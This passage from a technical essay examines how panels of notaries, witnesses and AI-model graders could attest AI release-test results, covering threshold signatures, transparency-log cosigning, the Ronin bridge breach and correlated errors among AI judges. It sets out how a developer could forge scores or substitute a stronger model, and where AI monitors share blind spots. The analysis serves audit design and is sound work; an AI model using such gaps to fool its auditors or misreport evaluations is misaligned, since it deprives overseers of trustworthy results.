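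The regulator can also limit the delay that a dissent causes. *Dispute Resolution Comparison for Optimistic Rollups (ARDC Research Deliverable)*, written for Arbitrum's community, discusses a design in which the waiting period could fall to one day if every validator checks in. One silent validator would restore the full seven-day wait but couldn't extend it further. In the release test, a dissent might similarly delay approval for a week while the regulator investigates.

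According to the same comparison, challengers put up money that they can lose if they raise false flags. Requiring the same of notaries would discourage nuisance dissents, but it would also discourage an honest notary that is fairly sure something is wrong and can't prove it. A fairer rule for notaries would penalise only a dissent that the regulator can show to be knowingly false, such as one with an invented log.

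Some dissents can't be checked. D might say that the developer cut its connection for two hours during the run, and the developer might blame D's equipment. The regulator can ask the other notaries whether they lost their connections. If f + 1 notaries report the same thing, at least one of them is honest, for the same reason that Castro and Liskov's client trusts f + 1 matching answers. A regulator could therefore act on one dissent that comes with proof, but require f + 1 dissents, or three of five notaries when f = 2, before rejecting a release on the notaries' word alone. If only D complains, the regulator can still ask the developer for its network logs before approving R.

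## What each signer in a group checks

A t-of-n rule protects a regulator from a false file only if honest notaries run a check that the file would fail, and then refuse to sign it. Suppose M passed 200 of the 400 tasks, but the developer writes an R that shows 350 passes and sends it to three notaries. Each notary hashes the file, finds a line for every task in T, and signs. The regulator requires all three signatures and gets them, although none of the notaries is corrupt.

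### Three signatures on one file, or three views of the run

In that example, the notaries cosigned a single observation made by the developer. Their signatures make it harder to replace R later or backdate it, since a cheat would need three keys, but they add no evidence about what M did beyond the developer's word.

Separate observation means that each notary sees the event through its own channel, not through another notary's report. The three notaries might each attach a recorder to the machine that runs M and log every task going in and every answer coming out. An R with 350 passes would then disagree with three logs. If notary C instead signs on the basis of A's log, the panel has three signatures but only two observations.

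Each notary could instead get the weights, check their hash against the one in the attestation, and run T on its own machines. M solves each task only half the time, so the notaries' pass counts would vary by chance and they couldn't all sign the same R. One might get 193 passes, another 204 and another 211. Two honest runs would differ by more than 28 passes about one time in twenty, so the regulator has to decide in advance how large a gap to accept. An R with 350 passes would fall far outside any sensible limit.

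Each method leaves part of the release-test claim unchecked. The table assumes that the regulator requires two signatures out of three.

| What the notaries do | How the developer could pass off 350 as M's score | What the notaries can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the file they receive | Write 350 in the file | Whether a run took place |
| Regrade the saved answers | Supply answers from a stronger model | Which model gave the answers |
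| Record the run | Load a stronger model, or corrupt two notaries | Whether the developer also ran the test elsewhere |
| Run the test themselves | Corrupt two notaries | What happened in the developer's own runs |

A regulator can ask what each signer would have noticed if the claim were false. If a signer would have noticed nothing, its signature isn't evidence for that claim, no matter how many others also signed.

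### Signers picked by the document's hash

The oldest of the group designs asks the least of its signers. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted dates that people could trust even when the timestamping service was corrupt. One of their two schemes does without a central service:

1. The client hashes the document.
2. The client feeds the hash to a pseudorandom generator, a public procedure that stretches a short input into a long sequence that looks random. The output picks k members from a public directory.
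3. The client sends the hash to those k members. Each one signs it together with the client's identity number and the current time.
4. The k signatures are the timestamp. Anyone can repeat the second step to confirm that the right members signed.

To get a false date, a cheat needs a document whose hash picks k signers who are all corrupt. If a fraction ε of the members are corrupt, the chance of this is εᵏ, so the cheat has to try (1/ε)ᵏ documents on average. With one member in ten corrupt and ten signers, that is ten billion documents. This was a lot in 1991, but a single graphics card now computes billions of hashes a second. With twenty signers, the cheat would need 10²⁰ tries, which would take about three hundred years at ten billion a second. Haber and Stornetta remark that the scheme could work even if 90% of the members were corrupt. By the same formula, 438 signers would then require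 slightly more than 10²⁰ tries.

They also expected the cheat to struggle to find a plausible document with a convenient hash. A developer wouldn't have this difficulty with a results file, because each added space gives it a new hash.

Some members will be offline, so Haber and Stornetta suggest accepting any k′ of the k signatures and choosing a larger k to make up for it. The increase has to be substantial, because if one member in ten is corrupt, accepting any 14 of 20 signatures instead of all 20 cuts the average number of tries a forger needs from 10²⁰ to about five billion.

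A regulator with a short list of notaries can't use the scheme as it stands. Suppose three of the ten notaries on the list are corrupt, and the hash is used to pick a panel of three. One of the 120 possible panels is entirely corrupt, so the developer needs about 120 versions of R to get that panel, which a script can produce almost instantly. The regulator can prevent this by drawing the panel itself, once, after the developer has registered the hash.

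Each signer in this scheme makes a separate observation by reading its own clock when the hash arrives, but it never sees the document. Haber and Stornetta warn that if time can pass between writing a document and stamping it, a stamp is evidence only that nobody backdated it. A stamp can also show that the document isn't older than the stamp, but only when stamping is part of the event being recorded. Their example is a telephone switch that can't connect the next call without information from the previous one. A notary that sends M newly written tasks achieves something similar, because the answers can't be older than the questions.

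Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, compared the random scheme with hash trees, in which people whose documents share a tree act as one another's witnesses. Only k members sign under the random scheme, but the whole membership is effectively the pool of witnesses because a cheat can't choose who signs. The signatures are themselves a record, so the evidence doesn't depend on witnesses keeping their files. A tree doesn't guarantee a minimum number of witnesses, or that any of them will save what they saw. The researchers suggested combining the methods. A company would chain its own records, a shared service would gather many companies' chains into a tree, and randomly picked members would sign only the root.

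### Witnesses that expose secret statements

The witnesses in CoSi see the statement they sign, and they can publish it. Syta and colleagues designed the protocol for authorities whose keys an intruder might steal and use in secret, as happened at DigiNotar. A browser would accept a certificate only if enough witnesses had signed it. An intruder with the authority's key would then have to steal many witnesses' keys too, or show the false certificate to honest witnesses, who keep public logs of what they sign. Without the witnesses' keys, the intruder could have used the false google.com certificate only after it appeared in those logs, where Google could have noticed a certificate it never ordered.

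In the release test, this protects the regulator from a developer that shows different people different files. If the regulator gets an R with 200 passes and customers get one with 350, both files need the witnesses' signatures, and anyone can find both in the witnesses' logs. If the developer gives everyone the file with 350, the logs contain only that file, with nothing to contradict it.

Syta and colleagues want witnesses to run whatever quick checks they can before signing. A witness can check that the stated time is roughly right, that the record has the next number in its sequence, that it contains the hash of the previous record, and that the authority hasn't already signed a different program under the same version number. Witnesses can't tell from these checks whether a certificate is true. The certificate authority may be the only one who knows whether a key belongs to the named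 website, just as the developer may be the only one who knows whether M gave the answers in R.

They do describe one deeper check. A witness to a software release could rebuild the program from its published source code and compare the result with the file it is about to sign. The rebuild is a separate observation, and it can take hours. The protocol can handle such delays with two signatures, one attesting that the witness has seen the statement and the other that it has validated it. A witness that runs out of time gives only the first. Alternatively, it can sign anyway, finish the check later and raise an alarm if the check fails, though by then somebody may have relied on the signature.

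The pair of signatures would suit a release test well. Five notaries could sign "seen" within seconds of receiving R, which fixes the file and its date, and add "validated" days later, after running M themselves. A regulator that can tell the two apart won't take a "seen" signature as evidence that the notary ran the test. A careful software rebuild gives an identical file, but a second run of M usually doesn't, so "validated" would have to mean that the scores agree within a stated margin.

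CoSi can use many witnesses because each one does so little. The two-second rounds with about 8,000 witnesses, mentioned earlier, came from a testbed that imposed a 200-millisecond round trip between any two witnesses. Even the slowest rounds took under three seconds. The researchers tested up to 33,825 witnesses, all running on 32 physical machines, and attributed the slower times at that size to overloaded machines. When the leader collected separate signatures instead of combining them, the process became impractical above about 256 witnesses. Adding CoSi to Google's certificate log took 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's work.

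### Witnesses that check a log's history

Witnesses for transparency logs have the narrower job of stopping a log from showing different histories to different people. The log's operator regularly publishes a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's size and root hash, and sends it to each witness with a consistency proof. The witness uses the proof to check that the new checkpoint extends the last one it accepted from that log. If it does, the witness signs the new checkpoint and stores it in place of the old one.

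Suppose the operator of a seven-entry log wants to show the regulator an attestation of 200 passes at entry 4 and show customers one of 350. The two versions have different roots. A witness that has signed the regulator's version will ask for proof that the customers' version extends it. No such proof exists because entry 4 differs, so the witness refuses to sign. The operator can still send one version to some witnesses and the other to the rest, and whether both can pass depends on the overlap between the groups of signers. The regulator and the customers must also use the same list of witnesses. If their lists have no names in common, two separate sets of honest witnesses can each sign a different version.

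*Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a specification that several log projects share, defines what a cosignature means. With the original type of cosignature, a witness attests that, as of a given time, the largest consistent version of the log it has observed has a given root. There may still be a second version that nobody showed to the witness. The witness also doesn't attest that the entries are true, and never needs to read them.

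A cosigner may make further statements, for example that it keeps a full copy of the log, or that it vouches for the link between names and keys in the entries. The cosigner announces these statements separately from the signature, and each key must stand for one fixed set of them. Two signatures on the same checkpoint can therefore look alike even if one signer copied the whole log and the other checked a few hashes. An auditor has to look up which statements each key stands for before counting signatures.

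Monitors have the job of reading the entries. They download the log and look for any that shouldn't be there. This works for web certificates because a website's owner knows which certificates it ordered. A false R has no such owner, although an outside testing company could recognise a false report of its own work. If the developer ran the test alone, nobody who reads the entry has anything to compare it with.

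In CoSi, witnesses cooperate to produce one signature. In the design that Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Think Global, Act Local*, each witness signs the checkpoint by itself, and the client gathers the signatures and decides how many it needs and from whom. They proved that this prevents split views as long as a threshold number of witnesses are honest. Sigsum, a public log for signatures, works this way. According to Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum*, each verifier holds a policy that lists the logs and witnesses it accepts and sets a rule for how many cosignatures it requires.

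Meiklejohn and colleagues could point to almost no deployment of any protocol for comparing views. There is more now, though much of it is still being tested. *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, which Filippo Valsorda of the software company Geomys published on Transparency.dev in December 2025, describes a server that lets people look up one another's encryption keys. Its log needs cosignatures from two of three witnesses, which are run by Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys. The witnesses add less than a second to each update.

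Valsorda writes that clients are safe from a split view unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log. But Geomys runs both the log and one of the three witnesses. It could show one history to Google's witness and another to Mullvad's, then sign both itself, producing two valid histories without outside help. There is no suggestion that Geomys would do this, and Valsorda took the witnesses from a testing list to show how the system works. Requiring all three signatures would remove the problem. Using three outside witnesses would too, because Geomys would then need at least one of them to collude.

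There are still few outside operators. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the company's witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs" and that its monitoring doesn't page anyone. According to Transparency.dev, TrustFabric runs staging witnesses and is still preparing its production one. TrustFabric also operates the whole ArmoredWitness network, so Transparency.dev counts the network as one "reputational unit", however many devices it contains. Transparency.dev calls for more independent operators.

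Web browsers are about to increase the demand for cosignatures. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard, makes logging part of issuing a certificate. The certificate authority signs a view of its own log, and other parties add cosignatures after checking the log, which they may also copy. Chrome already enforces these cosignatures in its test phase and requires participants to run a copy of the log that others can use. Ivezic (2026), in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*, reports that Apple's programme for certificate authorities has added a three-cosignature rule. According to Help Net Security's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026), Cloudflare plans to issue these certificates in production from the first quarter of 2027. AI auditors could borrow the software and perhaps the witnesses, which would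 protect against split views but would not check any test result.

### Several notaries for one web session

The notary takes part in a TLSNotary session, so adding notaries could produce separate observations. This would also address the collusion described earlier, in which one notary and the client pool their shares of the key. There are three main ways to add notaries.

The simplest way to use several notaries is to repeat the session with each one. If the outside testing company has posted "212 out of 400" on its website, the developer can load the page five times, each time with a different notary, and all five attest to the same text. TLSNotary measured 14.5 seconds for a small page over a cable connection, so five sessions run one after another would take a little over a minute. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the developer would need three corrupt notaries to fake a page.

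Repeating a session with different notaries fails if the page changes between sessions. Opacity's *zkTLS AVS*, a design by a company that sells notarised web data, gives the example of ten notaries who attest to a user's bank balance. After six sessions the user makes a card payment, and the last four notaries report a different balance. All ten are honest, but a rule that fines notaries who disagree with the majority would fine the last four. The method also fails for prices, which change too fast, and for replies from a language model, since asking M the same question five times may produce five different answers. Repeated sessions can confirm a posted score but not a particular answer from M.

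Another approach keeps one session and splits the notary's role. For example, three parties could each hold one part of the notary's secret number, n = n₁ + n₂ + n₃, and the client would have to corrupt all three to learn the session's secret. This protects against collusion, but the panel gets one shared observation instead of three.

The obstacle is the computation and bandwidth required. Methods for computing on secrets shared among many parties are fast at adding and multiplying, but the web's encryption protocol derives its keys by hashing the shared secret, and a hash consists of a very large number of small steps on individual bits. Opacity warns that the website may time out before the notaries finish. The method TLSNotary uses handles hashing better but suits two parties, and according to Opacity, extending it to more scales very poorly and is hard to engineer securely. Kumar (2024),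 in *2PC is for P2P*, rejects the idea for a similar reason, noting that even the two-party version uses a lot of bandwidth. Neither source gives measurements, and both argue for their own alternatives, but the explanation fits how the protocols work.

Opacity's alternative is to use one notary per claim and prevent the client from choosing it:

1. The client commits to a claim, such as a balance of $1 million.
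2. The system then picks a notary at random.
3. The client runs the session with that notary and proves that the result matches the claim.
4. A public log records the attempt, including a failed one.

A client that has $100 in the bank and wants a corrupt notary to certify $1 million will usually draw an honest one, and the log will record the failed attempt. If the client keeps trying until it draws the corrupt notary, the log will contain repeated failures before the success, so the system can reject the claim. To prevent the client from starting over under a new name, several notaries first certify which bank account belongs to it. They can all agree on that because an account's internal identifier doesn't change.

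This takes only one ordinary session per claim, but a forger who draws a corrupt notary on the first attempt leaves a clean log. If one notary in ten is corrupt, the chance of that is 10%. Honest clients sometimes fail too, because connections drop, so a practical system has to tolerate a few failures. If it tolerates two, the forger's chance rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Drawing three notaries for every claim would cut the forger's chance on the first attempt to roughly one in a thousand, but would bring back the extra work and the disagreements of repeated sessions.

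A developer has a fixed legal identity, so the regulator can skip the account check in a release test. But it should count failed attempts per developer rather than per model. Otherwise the developer could change one weight, register the result as a new model, and draw again.

Kumar also relies on one notary and calls in others only after a complaint. The design is for a marketplace that holds a buyer's money in escrow until the seller proves delivery with a notarised session. If the seller and the notary invent the session, the buyer has seven days to object. The buyer then repeats the notarisation with a majority of the notaries, using a page that shows no delivery, and the marketplace takes compensation from the lying notary's deposit. Each notary's deposit was at most 32 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, so the scheme can't fully insure a larger trade. A notary could also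 cheat many buyers before the first complaint, and Kumar concedes that its deposit might not cover them all. The client may also get to pick a nearby notary for speed, which makes it easier to find a corrupt one.

The marketplace works because a cheated buyer knows at once that the goods didn't arrive and can show a record that the seller can't edit. If a developer and a notary invent a test result, the victims are the customers, who may never find out. So for AI audits, the regulator would have to order the repeat sessions on a random sample of attestations, without waiting for a complaint.

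### Whose names are on the signature

Once several notaries have agreed on what to sign, they can combine their signatures in different ways. Suppose all five members of a panel sign R using Ed25519, a common signature scheme with 64-byte signatures.

| Form | Approximate size for five signers | Does it identify the signers? |
|---|---|---|
| List of separate signatures | 320 bytes | Yes |
| Multisignature with a list of signers | Under 100 bytes | Yes |
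| Threshold signature | 64 bytes | No |

CoSi uses a Schnorr multisignature, which adds the notaries' separate signatures together. Notary i has a secret number xᵢ and a public key Xᵢ = xᵢG, where G is a fixed public point, as in TLSNotary. To sign R, each notary picks a fresh secret number vᵢ and reveals Vᵢ = vᵢG. One notary adds these points to get V, then hashes V with R to get a number e. Each notary answers with rᵢ = vᵢ − exᵢ, and the sum of the answers is r. The signature consists of e and r.

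To check it, the regulator adds up the public keys of the notaries who are supposed to have signed, giving X, and computes

rG + eX = (Σvᵢ − eΣxᵢ)G + e(Σxᵢ)G = V

It then hashes V with R and checks whether the result equals e. If notary D didn't take part but its key is in the sum, the check fails, so the list of signers has to be correct.

A dishonest notary C could choose a number z and register zG − X_A as its own public key, where X_A is the public key of notary A. The two keys then add up to zG, so C can use z to produce a signature that appears to come from both notaries. To prevent this, Syta and colleagues require every signer to prove that it knows the secret number behind its public key, which C can't do for zG − X_A. A regulator that accepts multisignatures should run the same check when it adds a notary to its list.

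In a threshold signature scheme, the group has a single signing key. Each notary holds a share of it, and any t notaries can sign together without ever assembling the key, but fewer than t cannot sign. A standard way to make the shares is to pick a random curve that crosses the vertical axis at the secret key and give each notary one point on it. The curve is chosen so that any t points determine it, while t − 1 points reveal nothing about where it crosses the axis. FROST applies this method to Schnorr signatures. The result looks like an ordinary signature from one signer, and the regulator can't tell which t notaries produced it.

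A single group signature is convenient for software that needs a yes or no, because the software stores one public key and checks one signature. It can also protect notaries, since a developer that sees only the group's signature can't tell from it which notaries agreed to sign and which refused. For an auditor, the drawbacks outweigh these benefits for several reasons.

The regulator may need to discount a notary later. Suppose a 3-of-5 panel has attested to sixty release tests, with three signers each time, and the regulator then learns that a thief had notary B's key throughout. If every trio was equally likely, B took no part in about 24 of the sixty. If the attestations name their signers, the regulator can keep those 24 and re-examine the other 36. With threshold signatures, it can't tell which tests B signed and has to re-examine all sixty.

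A list of individual signatures also identifies notaries who cheat. If two conflicting versions of R carry valid signatures under a 4-of-5 rule, at least three notaries signed both, and the lists prove which ones. Two threshold signatures prove only that at least three of the five broke the rules, so each notary can deny being one of them.

Finally, an auditor has to connect each signature with what its signer checked. If a rule requires two notaries who recorded the run and one who reran the test, a signature that doesn't name its signers could come from three notaries who did neither. Threshold signing also fixes t, the number of signers required, when the group creates its key, so a customer who accepts three signatures and a regulator who wants four can't apply their own rules to the same attestation. If the notaries need protection from the developer, they could sign separately and give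 the list of names only to the regulator.

Signature size matters more as signers move to schemes that resist quantum computers. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* recommends ML-DSA-44, one such scheme, for new deployments, and Chrome will expect its cosigners to use ML-DSA. Each ML-DSA-44 signature takes 2,420 bytes, so five take about 12 kilobytes, which is a burden on a browser that opens thousands of connections but negligible next to a results file with 400 answers.

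*QUASI* reduces the burden for large groups by having each party sign only a piece of the statement. The statement is a 256-bit hash, written as 32 one-byte symbols. An error-correcting code expands it to 96 symbols, so that the encodings of any two different statements differ in at least 65 of them. Each party signs a few randomly chosen symbols. To pass off a different statement, an attacker must change at least 65 symbols, none of which an honest party has signed. *QUASI* sets the number of symbols per party so that the chance of honest parties leaving 65 or more symbols unsigned is below 1 in 2¹²⁸.

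Each party has less to sign in a larger group. With 862 parties, each needs to sign only two of the 96 symbols, a sixteenth of the work of signing all 32 original symbols. With 52 parties, each signs ten, about a third of the work. For small groups, the designers offer a version without the randomness, in which each member of a panel of seven would still sign about five sevenths of the statement.

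*QUASI* also gives a weaker guarantee than ordinary signatures. It assumes that the honest parties have already checked and agreed on one statement and will sign no other in the same context. If an attacker can get honest parties to sign two different statements, it may be able to combine the pieces into valid attestations of both. In the split-view example from the last section, the honest notaries sign different statements because the developer shows them different runs. A panel would have to compare its observations before signing, so the signature would record the agreement but not help reach it. The combined attestation can identify its signers, and the design does not promise to hide them. For an audit panel of five or seven, separate signatures are simpler and add almost no overhead.

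An attestation may also have to outlast its signature scheme. For example, a court in 2040 might examine a release test from 2026, when a quantum computer can already forge Ed25519 signatures. Bayer and colleagues worked out a remedy in 1992. Before the old scheme fails, somebody timestamps the file and its old signatures together using a newer scheme, which shows that the signatures existed when only the real notaries could have made them. Haber and Stornetta had suggested in 1991 that timestamping the old certificate alone would be enough. Bayer and colleagues included the file because, if the weakness is in the hash function, a forger could later produce a different file that fits the same certificate.

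## When several notaries fail together

A 3-of-5 rule protects a regulator when a forger has to corrupt three notaries one by one. If all five keep their signing keys with the same cloud company, an intruder who steals an administrator's password there can sign a false R in all five names, whether the regulator asks for three signatures or five. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault, attack or pressure disables or misleads several notaries at once.

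Engineers who build backup systems have long studied this problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a database of common-cause failures at power plants. The NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* counts failures as common-cause only if they have a single shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which is whatever lets that cause reach several components. In the cloud example, the stolen password is the cause and the shared cloud account is the coupling mechanism. A regulator can't stop password theft, but it can reject a panel whose keys are all protected by one password.

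### The floor that extra notaries can't lower

The earlier calculation gave each of five notaries a separate 5% chance of being corrupt, which made forgery possible 0.12% of the time under 3-of-5. Now add a 1% chance of one event that corrupts all five. If the event happens, the forger has every signature. If it doesn't, the old figure applies. The chance of forgery is therefore

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116 ≈ 0.011

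or about 1.1%, nearly ten times the earlier figure. The table repeats this for other rules.

| Rule | Forgery possible, separate failures only | Forgery possible, with the 1% shared event |
|---|---|---|
| One notary | 5% | 6.0% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% |
| 11-of-21 | 0.0000001% | 1.0% |

No rule gets the risk below 1%, because the shared event defeats all of them. A 3-of-5 panel is still about five times safer than one notary, down from about forty times without the shared event. Adding sixteen notaries would lower the panel's risk only from 1.1% to 1.0%, whereas halving the chance of the shared event would lower it to about 0.6%. The chance of blocking a true statement also has a minimum, because an outage that takes all five notaries offline blocks it under any threshold.

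Reliability engineers call the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause its beta factor. In this example it is 0.01 / 0.0595, or about 17%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports that an international safety standard gives an expected range of roughly 0.5% to 5% for electronic systems deliberately designed to differ from one another. Even with a beta factor of 5%, notaries that each fail 5% of the time would all fail together from a common cause 0.25% of the time, about twice the 0.12% from separate failures.

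### Five signatures from one intrusion

Ronin, a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity, lost about $600 million to a common-cause failure in March 2022. Its bridge released money when five of its nine verifiers, called validators, had signed. If each validator had an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, five or more would be corrupt in about one in 30,000 cases.

But Sky Mavis, the company that makes the game, ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, attackers compromised one Sky Mavis employee through targeted phishing and used that access to reach the company's validators. The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to Axie DAO, a separate organisation linked to the game. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had asked Axie DAO for help with a surge of users, and Axie DAO had authorised Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement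 ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and in March the attackers used it to obtain Axie DAO's signature from inside Sky Mavis's systems.

Sky Mavis noticed the theft six days later, after a user couldn't withdraw money. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators fell behind the network or got stuck, the blocking problem from the earlier section. Ronin then raised the threshold to eight. The same intrusion would have been three signatures short of the new threshold, but any two validators can now stop every withdrawal.

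Ronin identified the small number of validators as the root cause, and its long-term goal was more than 100, as The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) also reported. That diagnosis is incomplete, because security depends on how many signatures one intruder could obtain. If one company ran 45 of 101 validators and held old permissions to sign for six more, a single intrusion would still produce 51 signatures, a majority. A list of the validators' owners would have shown Sky Mavis one signature short of the threshold, and only a check of who could make each validator sign would have revealed the fifth.

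### People who make the same mistake separately

Notaries can also fail together without an attacker. Five honest notaries might each write their own script to grade M's answers, and all five scripts might accept the same wrong answers.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programmers who work separately make independent mistakes. In the 1980s some engineers proposed having several teams write the same program, running all the versions and accepting the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. They ran the resulting 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference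 program.

Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times in the million tests. This happened 1,255 times, and in two tests eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults the researchers found appeared in two or more programs. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. The angle between such points is either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is in the middle, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. Working at different universities didn't prevent this, since the common faults the researchers analysed appeared in versions from both.

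Most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience, and the programs were at most about a thousand lines long. Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other programs, and that separately written versions may still be worth having, though they help less than the independence assumption predicts. The cause of the shared failures still applies to notaries. Some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and notaries who grade from the same description of T face the same hard parts.

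### How much a similar reviewer adds

Ghanem and Al-Bander use a simple model to calculate how much a second reviewer adds. Suppose reviewer A misses a fault with probability p_A and reviewer B misses it with probability p_B. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 if they miss faults independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The chance that both miss a fault is

p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

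If notaries A and B each miss 10% of the wrong answers that R counts as correct, the share that both miss depends on ρ, the correlation between their misses. Both miss 1% if ρ = 0, 5.5% if ρ = 0.5, and 10% if ρ = 1, in which case B catches nothing that A misses.

The same correlation gives an effective number of reviewers. If n reviewers each miss a fault with probability p, the share of them that miss it varies from fault to fault, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. For independent reviewers the bracket equals 1, so the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Matching the two gives the number of independent reviewers that would vary as much:

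n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, five reviewers count as 1.7 independent ones and a hundred count as 1.98. As the number of reviewers grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so no number of reviewers with this correlation counts as more than two independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much AI models that evaluate text make the same errors. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their answers were checked against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about as much as 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent models with the same individual error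 rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Choosing models from different companies barely helped. The average correlation was 0.39 for models from different companies and about 0.44 for models from the same one, and the three most similar pairs of models were all from different companies. Some of the shared "errors" may reflect ambiguous sentences on which people also disagreed. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes.

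More recent models don't seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested models on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but together carried only about 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the combined panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the three strongest models alone reached 93.3%. The effective number measures how much the reviewers duplicate one another, so a regulator also needs to know how accurate they are.

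If five notaries each regrade M's answers with a leading AI model, the regulator has only one or two independent opinions on the grading, even if the notaries have different owners, keys and countries. Their five signatures still count separately as protection against a stolen key. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) similarly argues that the rule n ≥ 3f + 1 is unsafe when the voters are AI models, because it assumes that computers fail independently. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) proposes measuring how much of the panel's vote can land on the same wrong answer, because counting providers doesn't reveal it.

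### When one different reviewer beats many similar ones

Ghanem and Al-Bander also model why reviewers miss the same faults. With probability γ, a fault deceives every reviewer that shares some component, such as an AI model. Otherwise each reviewer misses it separately with probability q. The chance that all k reviewers miss it is then

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

Adding reviewers shrinks the qᵏ term towards zero but doesn't change γ, just as the 1% event remained in the five-notary example. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and their correlation is 0.44, about what Kohli's panel implies, γ is 4.6%, so at least 4.6% of faults would get through however many reviewers there were. Two reviewers whose misses were independent would let 1% through, so adding one independent reviewer to the first would catch more faults than adding any number of reviewers this correlated.

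The conclusion depends on the assumption that similar reviewers all miss certain faults. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the study, pointed out that the same correlation could arise without such faults if some faults are just harder to spot than others. The table compares the two explanations for reviewers who each miss 10% of faults.

| Number of reviewers | All miss a fault: shared blind spot | All miss a fault: some faults are harder | All miss a fault: independent reviewers |
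|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% | 1% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% | 0.0000001% |

The two explanations give the same numbers for one or two reviewers and begin to differ at three, so a test on pairs can't distinguish them. If harder faults are the whole explanation, each additional similar reviewer still helps, though far less than an independent one would. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the objection and treat 4.6% as the highest floor the data allow.

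They also acknowledge that a reviewer with nothing in common with the audited system is an ideal. Under their assumptions, if the auditor used a different company's model and tools, both sides would still miss 4.9% of faults. That is slightly worse than the 4.6% floor above, but better than any number of reviewers from the audited system's model family, which would miss at least 9%. If the auditor also used a fixed program for the most important checks, the 4.9% would fall to 1.4%. In the release test, such a program could compare each of M's answers with the answer key without using an AI model. It would not check anything it wasn't written to check, including whether the answers came from M.

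### Grading an audit on three axes

Ghanem and Al-Bander use this model to grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three axes. The table paraphrases their scale.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited AI system | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited party reviews itself | The same AI model family, tools and hosting | The AI system, which writes its own account |
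| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Some tools or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or the provider that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited party pays | At most a cloud company | The provider, but only before signing, because outside witnesses check the log |
| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI model and no route for the data | Only someone who has broken the attestation hardware |

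The whole audit gets the lowest of its three grades. Suppose a regulator appoints an auditor for the release test (3), but the auditor regrades the answers with the developer's model (0) and relies on the developer's account of the run (0), so the audit gets 0. The argument for using the lowest grade is that a cheat can choose which weakness to exploit. An independent owner doesn't stop the auditor's model from making the same mistakes as the developer's, and a different model doesn't help if the developer can rewrite the log.

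Taking the lowest grade makes sense only if a 1 on one axis is as bad as a 1 on another, and nothing guarantees that. Each axis is ranked separately, so splitting one level into two on a single axis would change the grades of some audits even though the audits themselves were the same. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede this, and their own calculations show the problem. An internal team with a different model and attested records has grades of 1, 3 and 3, so its overall grade is 1, yet in the worst case it finds and reports 51.6% of the faults that the audited system missed. For an audit graded 2 on every axis, the figure is only 45.8%, despite the higher overall grade. A regulator should therefore ask for all three grades, not only the lowest.

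These percentages come from a calculation about an imaginary AI agent that checks a company's invoices. The researchers chose the inputs and didn't measure any real audit. In their central example, an internal audit team runs a second agent on the same model family and reads the provider's logs. The team finds and reports 5.9% of missed faults in two of the four types considered. This figure multiplies an assumed 60% chance that the team reports what it finds by a 9.9% chance that the second agent catches the fault, which follows from assuming that 90% of its misses have a shared cause. Plausible values for these two inputs give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

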